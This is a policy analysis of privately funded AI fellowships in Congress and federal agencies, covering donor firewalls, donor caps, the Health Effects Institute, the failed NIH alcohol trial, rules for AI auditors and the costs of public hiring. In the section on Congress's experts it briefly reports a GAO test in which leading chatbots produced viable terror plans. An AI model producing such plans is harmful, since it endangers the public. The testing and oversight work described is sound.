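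- Agreed: never ask fellows to promote a position or report on their host's private business.
- Disputed: recruit experts on present harms as well as catastrophic risk. Equal influence favours a broad pool, but Reich would let one foundation specialise if others tried something different.
- Disputed: place fellows only in think tanks. Lechterman's and Cordelli's principles lean this way, though both leave room for limited help inside government.

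Placed staff:

- Agreed: tell the host who pays them, where they have worked and whether they hope to work for a grantee of the same funder.
- Agreed: take instructions only from the host.
- Agreed: separate facts from value judgements in their advice, and include serious options they dislike.
- Disputed: put their own priorities aside. Cordelli would expect it of someone in an agency, but a senator may have picked a fellow because they share priorities.
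- Disputed: stand aside from any issue in which their funder has a stake. This would reduce dependence, but could leave an AI specialist with almost nothing to do.

Host offices:

- Agreed: choose the fellow themselves, and have a permanent member of staff supervise the work.
- Agreed: name the fellow and the source of the salary on a public page.
- Agreed: get a second opinion on important technical advice from someone with a different funder.
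- Disputed: replace the fellow with a publicly paid specialist by a fixed date. Lechterman and Cordelli have the firmest reasons to insist, while Reich would first want to know whether the experiment had worked.
- Disputed: accept fellows from foundations but refuse them from companies. A company's financial stake is a reason to treat it differently, but on Lechterman's principle neither should pay a legislator's staff for long.

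## Pooled funds and firewalls between donors and placements

Under all five theories of legitimacy, funders should keep out of decisions about where experts are placed and what they work on. Outsiders can't easily check whether funders keep a promise to do so, so some programmes build a firewall, a rule or structure that keeps donors away from those decisions and limits what they can ask for. Another approach is a pooled fund, in which several donors combine their money and a body that none of them controls decides how to spend it. A programme funded this way has less to lose by refusing a donor's request.

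Either can fail by guarding the wrong decision. A placement involves at least seven:

| Decision | How a donor could influence it | Rule that would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives | Become too large a funder to lose | Cap any one donor's share |
| Which fields to cover | Offer money only for AI, or only for catastrophic risk | Accept only general support, and let a board without donors choose the fields |
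| Which people to select | Sit on the panel or recommend friends | Use an independent panel and keep applications from donors |
| Which office each person joins | Ask for an introduction to a particular senator's staff | Let fellows and offices choose each other, and tell donors only afterwards |
| Who supervises | Suggest a topic, or ask the fellow for news | Let only the host direct the work, and have fellows report any contact from donors |
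| Whether to renew the money | Hint that next year's grant depends on this year's results | Commit the money for several years |
| What to publish | Ask the programme to keep a name or a bad evaluation quiet | Publish donors, amounts and all evaluations |

A donor can also avoid most of these rules by paying for a new programme. For example, a donor who wants more AI staff in federal agencies could fund a fellowship for that purpose instead of pressing the people who run a general one. Horizon's call for applicants, as posted by Binghamton University, also mentions an AI Rapid Response Fellowship that places experienced people in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Nothing suggests that a donor asked for it, but whoever created it chose the subject and the branch of government before anyone applied.

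### How the fellowship programmes compare

TechCongress has the strictest rules on donors. According to TechCongress' *About Us*, it takes no corporate money, gets no more than 25% of its budget from any one funder, and gives funders no influence over selection, training or offices. For the AI fellowship it ran in federal agencies from 2024, TechCongress promised an independent selection board and removed names from applications. This makes favouritism harder, though an applicant's essay could still show how much she worries about catastrophe. Fellows also had to sign a statement that they had no disqualifying conflict of interest, including through their partners' finances (TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship*).

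Horizon is probably better protected from donor influence at the matching stage than TechCongress was. Horizon's fellows decide which hosts to approach, and nearly all the fellows find a place, whereas TechCongress settled its agency placements when it made each offer. If TechCongress's other rules had failed, a donor who wanted to put someone in the Commerce Department would have had fewer people to persuade than at Horizon.

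Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the funder played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it was incubating the programme. That would cover two of the seven decisions: who is selected and which office they join. It would not cover the earlier choice of fields. Open Philanthropy introduced the first class of "our Technology Policy Fellowship" as 15 people working on AI or biosecurity. A funder that has already chosen the fields has less reason to interfere with the choice of people.

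Horizon's savings also protect it if a donor threatens not to renew a grant. Grantable puts its assets at $20.0 million in 2024, when it spent $5.2 million. At that rate, it could have run for almost four years without another gift. Horizon has been less open about its donors. In 2023, Politico asked co-founder Remco Zwetsloot how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and he did not answer.

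The AAAS spreads the choice of fellows across more organizations than either. Separate scientific societies have sponsored many of its congressional fellows, and the American Chemical Society, for example, picks and pays its own. A donor who won over one society would gain no influence over the others. This protection did not extend to the AI cohort, because it had its own donors, including technology companies.

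Firewalls have their own drawback because an intermediary can hide a donor as well as restrain one. David Skaggs, the former congressman who wanted full disclosure from Horizon, asked Politico's readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through an "ostensibly arm's-length foundation." Keeping AIPAC out of the interviews would reassure few people about those experts.

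### An institute that regulators and car makers share

The best-tested design comes from research on air pollution. In the late 1970s, US vehicle makers had to study the health effects of their emissions, but they and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other's science. In 1980 they jointly launched a nonprofit, the Health Effects Institute. Its then president described its history and rules in a talk, *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022). The EPA pays half of the core budget, and 28 vehicle and engine makers pay the other half (EPA, *Grantee Research Project Results*). The government's share was $25 million for 2015 to 2020 (EPA, *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, 2019).

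Both sides have to accept the institute's board, and both can comment on the research plan that the institute rewrites every five years, but they have no control after that. The board appoints a research committee without asking the sponsors, and that committee chooses studies by open competition. A separate review committee then criticises the finished work. The institute publishes every result, welcome or not, with the reviewers' commentary. It takes no policy positions, because its board feared that people would read later findings as support for positions it had already taken.

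In 1986 Congress's auditors found that officials at the agency and in the industry both considered the research credible and objective (GAO, *Air Quality Standards*). The sponsors' opinion is not an independent test, but each had good reason to complain if the research favoured the other. A better sign came in 2000, when the institute published its reanalysis of two large studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The reanalysis largely confirmed the studies' findings, a result that engine makers would not have wanted.

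Independence may have made the research less useful to the agency, because a sponsor that can't choose the studies will pay for some it doesn't need. The agency rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to its current questions, and the auditors thought more dialogue would raise the number of useful projects.

The institute works largely because its sponsors want different things. If either the regulator or the manufacturers tried to steer a study, the other would protest. A fund that pooled money from 20 foundations worried about AI catastrophe would have no such check. The closest equivalent for placements would take money from AI companies, safety donors and civil-rights groups, and have a board that all of them accepted. Agreeing on a board would be harder than it was for the institute in 1980, since there are more than two sides and Anthropic could claim to belong to two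 of them.

A fellowship would also lack one of the institute's main safeguards, which is that reviewers read every study. Nobody outside a Senate office can read what a fellow writes for the senator, so reviewers could examine only how the fellowship selects and trains people.

### How the alcohol trial failed

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the US government's medical research, relied on a simpler firewall for a trial of moderate drinking. The trial was to cost around $100 million and follow more than 7,000 people for years, half of them abstaining and half having one drink a day (MPR News' *NIH cancels study of possible alcohol effects* (2018)). Drinks companies, including Anheuser-Busch InBev, Heineken and Diageo, were to pay for most of it. They committed $67.7 million, against $20 million from the NIH's own alcohol institute, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's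 *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018).

To keep the companies at a distance, their money went through a separate charity, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* records that when the New York Times reported the arrangement in July 2017, the alcohol institute's director, George Koob, said the money had "no strings attached".

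By then the harm had been done. In 2014, years before anyone had taken part in the trial, scientists proposing it had described its result to the drinks executives who would pay for it. PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* quotes their pitch that the trial "represents a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe." They also said it would provide the level of evidence needed to recommend alcohol as part of a healthy diet.

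In March 2018 the NIH's director, Francis Collins, ordered a review. It found that the fault went well beyond the sales pitch:

- A few employees of the alcohol institute had broken the rules on soliciting gifts, The Hospitalist reported.
- Staff and outside researchers had biased the grant competition towards particular scientists, according to Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency*.
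- Contacts between staff and the industry appeared to "intentionally bias the framing" of the trial's scientific premise, in words that *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* (2018) quotes from the report.

The NIH also doubted that the design would properly address other effects of drinking, such as cancer (DAIC's *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018)). Even if the trial measured heart disease well, measuring cancer badly could make a daily drink look healthier than it is.

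The trial stopped enrolling people in May 2018, when it had 105 participants. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew its money in June, and the NIH cancelled the trial on 15 June, after its advisers voted unanimously to end it. Koob now called the trial "irrevocably damaged." It had spent $11.8 million of private money and $4 million of public money, or about $150,000 per participant.

The Washington Times (2018) reported that the inquiry cleared the foundation of responsibility. The foundation had passed the money along as it was supposed to, and the companies did not have to give instructions afterwards. They had influence because scientists who wanted their money shaped the research question to attract it. That would be harder at the Health Effects Institute, because sponsors pay for a whole programme of research and a committee they did not choose picks the studies.

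A fellowship would fail in the same way if its director told a donor that the fellows would help get AI licensing through Congress, then chose people likely to try. No evidence has emerged that anyone at Horizon did this, and Horizon told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that its written fundraising policy rules out such gifts. But the people who apply that policy also need the money, as the scientists did. Publishing the proposals a programme sends to donors would let outsiders see what it had promised, and would have stopped the NIH's pitch to the drinks companies.

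### Five donors with one outlook

TechCongress's 25% cap on each funder's share is meant to let it withstand offending any one of them. A stricter cap of 20% would require at least five donors. Suppose five foundations each give $1 million a year to a fellowship with a $5 million budget, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year because it dislikes something a fellow has done.

If the five make up their minds independently, the chance that three or more leave in the same year is:

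10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is less than 1%, and the programme could probably survive the loss of one or two. But if all five rely on the same adviser and share its outlook, they will tend to leave together. In the extreme case, the programme has a 10% chance of losing everything, the same as with a single donor giving the full $5 million. The five would also agree about what to fund. If they all cared most about engineered pandemics, a director who wanted their support would know which fellowships to offer.

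Something like this could easily happen among safety donors. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to the donors it advises, and each donor who follows the advice counts separately towards a cap. Anthropic employees with money to give away would count as hundreds of donors, though their wealth depends on the same company's shares.

TechCongress has more varied funders than Horizon, but a sceptic could ask the same question about them. The Ford Foundation's *Techcongress Foundation* records a grant of $615,000 for the year from October 2023. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two grants of $450,000 each, and the Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* lists one of $250,000. Ford and Packard were among the ten philanthropies that in 2023 promised $200 million for work on present harms. A conservative might see these funders as effectively a single donor, much as an ethics researcher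 sees Horizon's funders.

Donor-advised funds make a cap even harder to apply. Grantable lists $11.5 million in gifts to Horizon in 2024, about 97% of which came through three managers of such funds. One of them, the National Philanthropic Trust, supplied 65%, which would break any realistic cap, but that $7.5 million could have come from one person or from 30. The same problem arises in American tax law. To qualify as publicly supported, a charity can generally count only a small part of a large donor's gifts, but it can usually count money from a donor-advised fund in full.

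Caps can also cost a programme a lot of money. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of the $30.1 million that Grantable records for Horizon between 2022 and 2024. To bring that share down to 20% without finding new donors, Horizon would have had to refuse $7.3 million, about a quarter of its total. A cap from the start would have stopped it from opening. Its 2022 revenue of $11,937,990 exactly equalled the Good Ventures grant plus $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. A cap that tightened over five years or so would be more realistic for a new organisation.

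The cap would work better if a programme first counted donors as one when their money has the same original source, when one adviser chooses their grants, or when they own large stakes in the same company. Shared opinions are harder to handle, because people sometimes agree for good reasons. A programme could instead look for donors who disagree with its existing ones and see whether they would pay for fellows on the same terms.

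### Horizon's grants to other programmes

An office that is uneasy about Horizon's donors can get a fellow from another program, such as TechCongress, but Horizon has given money to TechCongress too. Senator Mike Rounds has had fellows from both, one from Horizon in 2023 and one from TechCongress in 2025. Impala, a database built from tax filings, lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to the AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. Horizon's grants to all recipients came to about $1.2 million. Grantable's figures imply that Horizon gave out nearly $1.1 million of this in 2023, about a quarter of its spending that year.

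Much of the money Horizon passed on to TechCongress in 2023 probably came originally from Moskovitz and Tuna, because Good Ventures and its sister fund had supplied all of Horizon's income the year before. TechCongress could have recorded Horizon as a new donor. An office that compared the names of funders would then have thought the two programmes more separate than they were.

The sums are too small to give Horizon control of the recipients. Its $240,000 is well under half of what Ford gave TechCongress for a single year, and $150,000 is little for a society as large as the AAAS. The purpose of the grants is also unclear, and Horizon may have been paying these organisations to employ or host its own fellows. The Federation of American Scientists ran a fellowship devoted exclusively to AI safety in early 2025, but Horizon's money may have had nothing to do with it.

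If the grants did support rival fellowships, they gave offices more places to find a specialist, which makes Horizon less of a gatekeeper, but they also tied more of those places to one fortune. TechCongress could address that dependence by tracing each gift to its original source before applying its cap, so that $240,000 from Horizon counted mostly as money from Good Ventures.

### Proposed rules for AI auditors

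Some bills before Congress would have the government license private bodies to evaluate AI models, and their drafters face the same choice between banning a source of money and limiting what it can buy. In November 2026 ethanelasky, whose LessWrong post described a possible ban on evaluators that take money from lab-linked funders, listed two other conditions under discussion: evaluators would have to be for-profit companies, and they would have to wait some time before hiring anyone who had left a frontier lab, even someone with no shares in it. The drafts may have changed since.

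He objects that such rules could exclude METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which are among the most experienced groups in the field, though not every condition would affect each of them. A less experienced start-up might qualify because it had fewer conflicts of interest on paper. A lab could then hire the start-up, pass its tests and avoid blame for not choosing someone better. Losing access to the experienced groups would matter most after a serious incident, when the government would want the best investigators.

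The for-profit rule is the hardest to defend. A company that depends on fees from the labs it tests has a strong reason to keep them happy, as credit rating agencies did with the banks whose securities they rated before 2008. METR, a nonprofit, takes no money from AI companies. The ban on lab-linked funders has a better justification, since a foundation with billions in Anthropic shares could cancel an evaluator's grant after a harsh report. But a five-year grant that the foundation could not withdraw would remove most of that threat and leave the evaluator in business. The Health Effects Institute gets half its core funding from the companies whose products it studies, and protects its independence by limiting what they can decide.

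A narrower rule that bars testers only from auditing their former employers could also replace the hiring ban. Suppose an evaluator has 12 testers, of whom four recently left OpenAI and three recently left Anthropic. A ban on recent lab staff would leave five testers for every audit, while the narrower rule would leave eight for OpenAI and nine for Anthropic. Testers might still go easy on a lab they hoped to join, so they would also need to agree not to take a job at any lab they had recently audited.

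## Paying for the expertise with public money

Donor caps and firewalls would matter much less if the government paid for its own AI experts. Horizon's co-founder already says the government should have permanent experts, and most of his critics would probably agree. The cost is small. The harder problems are that politicians can cut a public body's funding or pressure it, and that a public salary doesn't change where experts come from or what they believe.

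### The office Congress closed

Congress has employed its own technology experts before. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees judging a scientific programme had to rely on "the very scientists who will spend the money," while the president had his own advisers. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

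Committee leaders asked for studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. According to Physics Today, outside experts reviewed each assessment, and each assessment set out several policy options. A senator could therefore see more choices than a single aide might list. In 23 years the office produced about 750 reports and papers. By 1995 it had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

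Republicans won Congress in 1994 promising smaller government, and the next year Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. Critics called the office's reports slow, costly and sometimes biased, but their main argument was that other bodies already did the same work. The Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls the saving from defunding the office largely symbolic. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, suggests that neutrality made the office harder to defend because it made the office look too much like the larger Congressional Research Service.

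The complaint about slowness was fair, but such an office doesn't have to be slow. Transformer reports that Germany kept its equivalent office and had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared.

Congress never repealed the law that set up the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget included no money for it. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost about $100 million a year.

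Two older bodies give Congress some publicly funded expertise. The Congressional Research Service, which had $125 million and 543 employees in 2019, answers members' questions and writes background reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had $589 million and 3,250 employees that year, but produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Its science team has since grown to more than 100 of a planned 140 people, and the GAO has reported on a test in which leading chatbots produced viable terror plans, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). This work is useful to every member, but neither body can give a senator an aide who works on her bill all week.

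### The American and British testing institutes

The executive branch has its own specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members ask for more. The think tank IFP puts the centre's working budget at about $15 million, including a loan from a government technology fund.

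IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. In June a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But authorising money only permits Congress to spend it later. The OTA, for example, is still authorised but has had no budget for three decades.

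Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American centre's $10 million, and says it has more than 100 technical staff. IFP estimates that a technical post at the American centre costs about $350,000, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. Four or five privately funded fellows would make up about a tenth of a technical team that size.

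The two institutes differ less in pay. Most British offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, or about $85,000 to $190,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The ordinary American federal pay scale in Washington reached $195,200 in 2025, and the American centre can use special hiring powers to pay senior researchers more. Britain had to exempt its institute from the usual civil service limits to pay this much.

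Britain's AISI also has more freedom than the American institute over whom it hires. It can recruit people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, whereas most American civil service jobs require citizenship. It doesn't make applicants answer interview questions in the civil service's set format, and some posts need no security vetting.

### The Tech Force and its company managers

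The United States has also tried hiring technologists in large numbers. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, launched the US Tech Force to place about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, in federal agencies for two years. Fortune (2025) reported salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. Horizon's middle rate for 2027 is $130,000, so the government can outbid it.

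Hiring started slowly. Only 10 recruits had begun work by May, but the number reached about 60 in June and about 500 by mid-November. FedScoop reported that some officials blamed lengthy onboarding and veterans' preference rules. Still, half the planned cohort was at work 11 months after the launch. Horizon's current applicants will wait nearly as long between applying and starting, although they train for part of that time.

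Technology companies play a large part in the programme. The first partners OPM listed included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and xAI. They provide training, nominate some of their own staff for government posts and help alumni find jobs in industry. More than 100 managers were to come from the companies, many of them on leave and still formally employed there, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

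These managers can keep company stock that they have been awarded but don't yet own. Federal law bars outside pay for government work, so OPM asked the Justice Department whether the stock counted as such pay. The department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) considers an employee who receives his shares in equal quarterly instalments over three years. If the whole award were worth $600,000, he would receive $200,000 during a year in government, as much as the top Tech Force salary.

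The department concluded that such stock is generally legal, because it rewards earlier work and the employee would also receive it on any other kind of leave. In its opinion, the department assumed that recruits will stay out of anything affecting their employer and will not make policy. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that "in the Bush administration, this would have been a no-go."

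Fortune (2026) reported that Kupor, OPM's director, also promised to keep company recruits away from purchasing decisions. At the Commerce Department, company nominees apply through advertisements that don't appear in public job searches, but they take the same technical tests as everyone else and undergo an extra conflict-of-interest check (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program*, 2026).

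An Nvidia manager on this programme would draw a government salary while owning shares in a company that sells AI chips. A Horizon fellow draws a privately funded salary but need not own shares in any AI company. An office therefore learns rather little about who gains from an expert's advice by knowing who pays the expert, and it should ask about shares and future jobs in both cases.

### What it would cost to replace the fellows in Congress

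The Tech Force serves agencies, so it doesn't help Congress. Nobody publishes a full count of outside-funded AI fellows there, but a rough estimate is possible with these assumptions:

- TechCongress has 15 fellows in the House and Senate. All of them count, although some work on other technology.
- Horizon has 35 people in training or placement, and about half of them, 18, work in Congress. The rest are in agencies and think tanks.
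- The AAAS and other programmes supply another 12 who work on AI. This figure is a guess.
- Congress fills all 45 posts all year.
- Benefits add 35% to salary, except in the highest estimate, which uses IFP's full cost with overheads.

| Pay level | Salary | Cost per post | Cost of 45 posts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon's middle rate for 2027 | $130,000 | $175,500 | $7.9 million |
| Middle of the Tech Force range | $175,000 | $236,250 | $10.6 million |
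| IFP's figure for the testing centre | $195,200 | $350,000 | $15.8 million |

The number of fellows is the weakest assumption. With 30 fellows the middle estimate falls to $7.1 million, and with 60 it rises to $14.2 million. None of these figures is large, and the original middle estimate is about a quarter of the OTA's final budget in today's money.

Replacing the fellows would still leave most offices without a specialist. Giving one to each of the 535 members would cost $126 million a year at the middle rate, more than Graves's estimate for a new OTA that could serve them all. A sensible compromise might be a shared office for technical analysis and a few dozen specialists on the committees that write AI bills, with some of those positions reserved for the minority party.

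### Why public pay does not remove bias

A public salary removes one source of influence, because no donor can threaten to stop paying it. It does much less to change where the experts come from. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. These are strong qualifications, but the career paths resemble those that Horizon's critics object to.

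Suppose 70% of former fellows think catastrophic risk is the most important issue in AI policy, compared with 30% of other qualified applicants. If Congress filled half its new posts from each group, 50% of its specialists would hold that view. Open recruitment would have brought the share below the fellows' 70% without any test of opinion, but only because half the posts went to people from outside the fellowships. If an office simply hired the fellow it already had, only the source of the salary would change.

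Public experts also depend on politicians, as the OTA's closure showed. The American testing centre had already lost two directors in 2026 when the administration planned, in October, to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Some people argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried. That closeness could also make it harder for the centre to publish a finding the president dislikes.

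Even the GAO, Congress's own watchdog, is exposed to political influence. In November President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, deputy director of the White House budget office, to lead it. Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*, reports that a Senate committee aide said the choice had bypassed a bipartisan process meant to give Congress a say. Ueland insisted that he was not "a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). He may turn out to be independent, but an office that relied on the GAO for all its AI advice would be depending on that.

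Private money can also return to a public body. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could help NIST, including by paying for fellowships. Drinks companies funded the failed alcohol trial through a similar foundation. A NIST foundation would need to publish its donors and what it had promised them, as Horizon should.

### Whether fellowships delay public hiring

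Private fellowships could make Congress less willing to pay for experts, but they can't be the original cause of its reluctance. AAAS fellows worked in Congress alongside the OTA for more than two decades. Congress closed the OTA 27 years before Horizon's first cohort, and turned down the 2019 attempt to revive it before Horizon existed. The GAO's science team then roughly doubled while AI fellowships grew.

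Thirty of TechCongress's 130 fellows became full-time congressional staff, which is a real contribution to public capacity. But the figure doesn't show whether Congress created new posts for technologists. If a former fellow takes over a job that a lawyer used to do, Congress gains a technologist without paying for more staff, but if an office creates a new technology post after a fellow leaves, the fellowship has probably led Congress to spend more. Payroll records could show how often each happens, and whether offices that hosted fellows create such posts more often than similar offices that did not.

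Publicly funded fellowships have a related weakness. The Commerce Department can extend a Tech Force term to four years but promises no job afterwards. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* that a House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent posts.

Congress could go further and agree with the private programmes to take over their costs gradually. An office might get a fellow free for the first year, then have the money to pay half the cost of a successor in the second and all of it in the third. At the middle rate, that would cost about $118,000 in the second year and $236,000 in the third. Ethics rules might need to change to let the office and the donor split the cost in the second year, and some offices would drop out once they had to pay. By the third year, the remaining offices would have a specialist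 paid entirely with public money, and the donor could stop paying.
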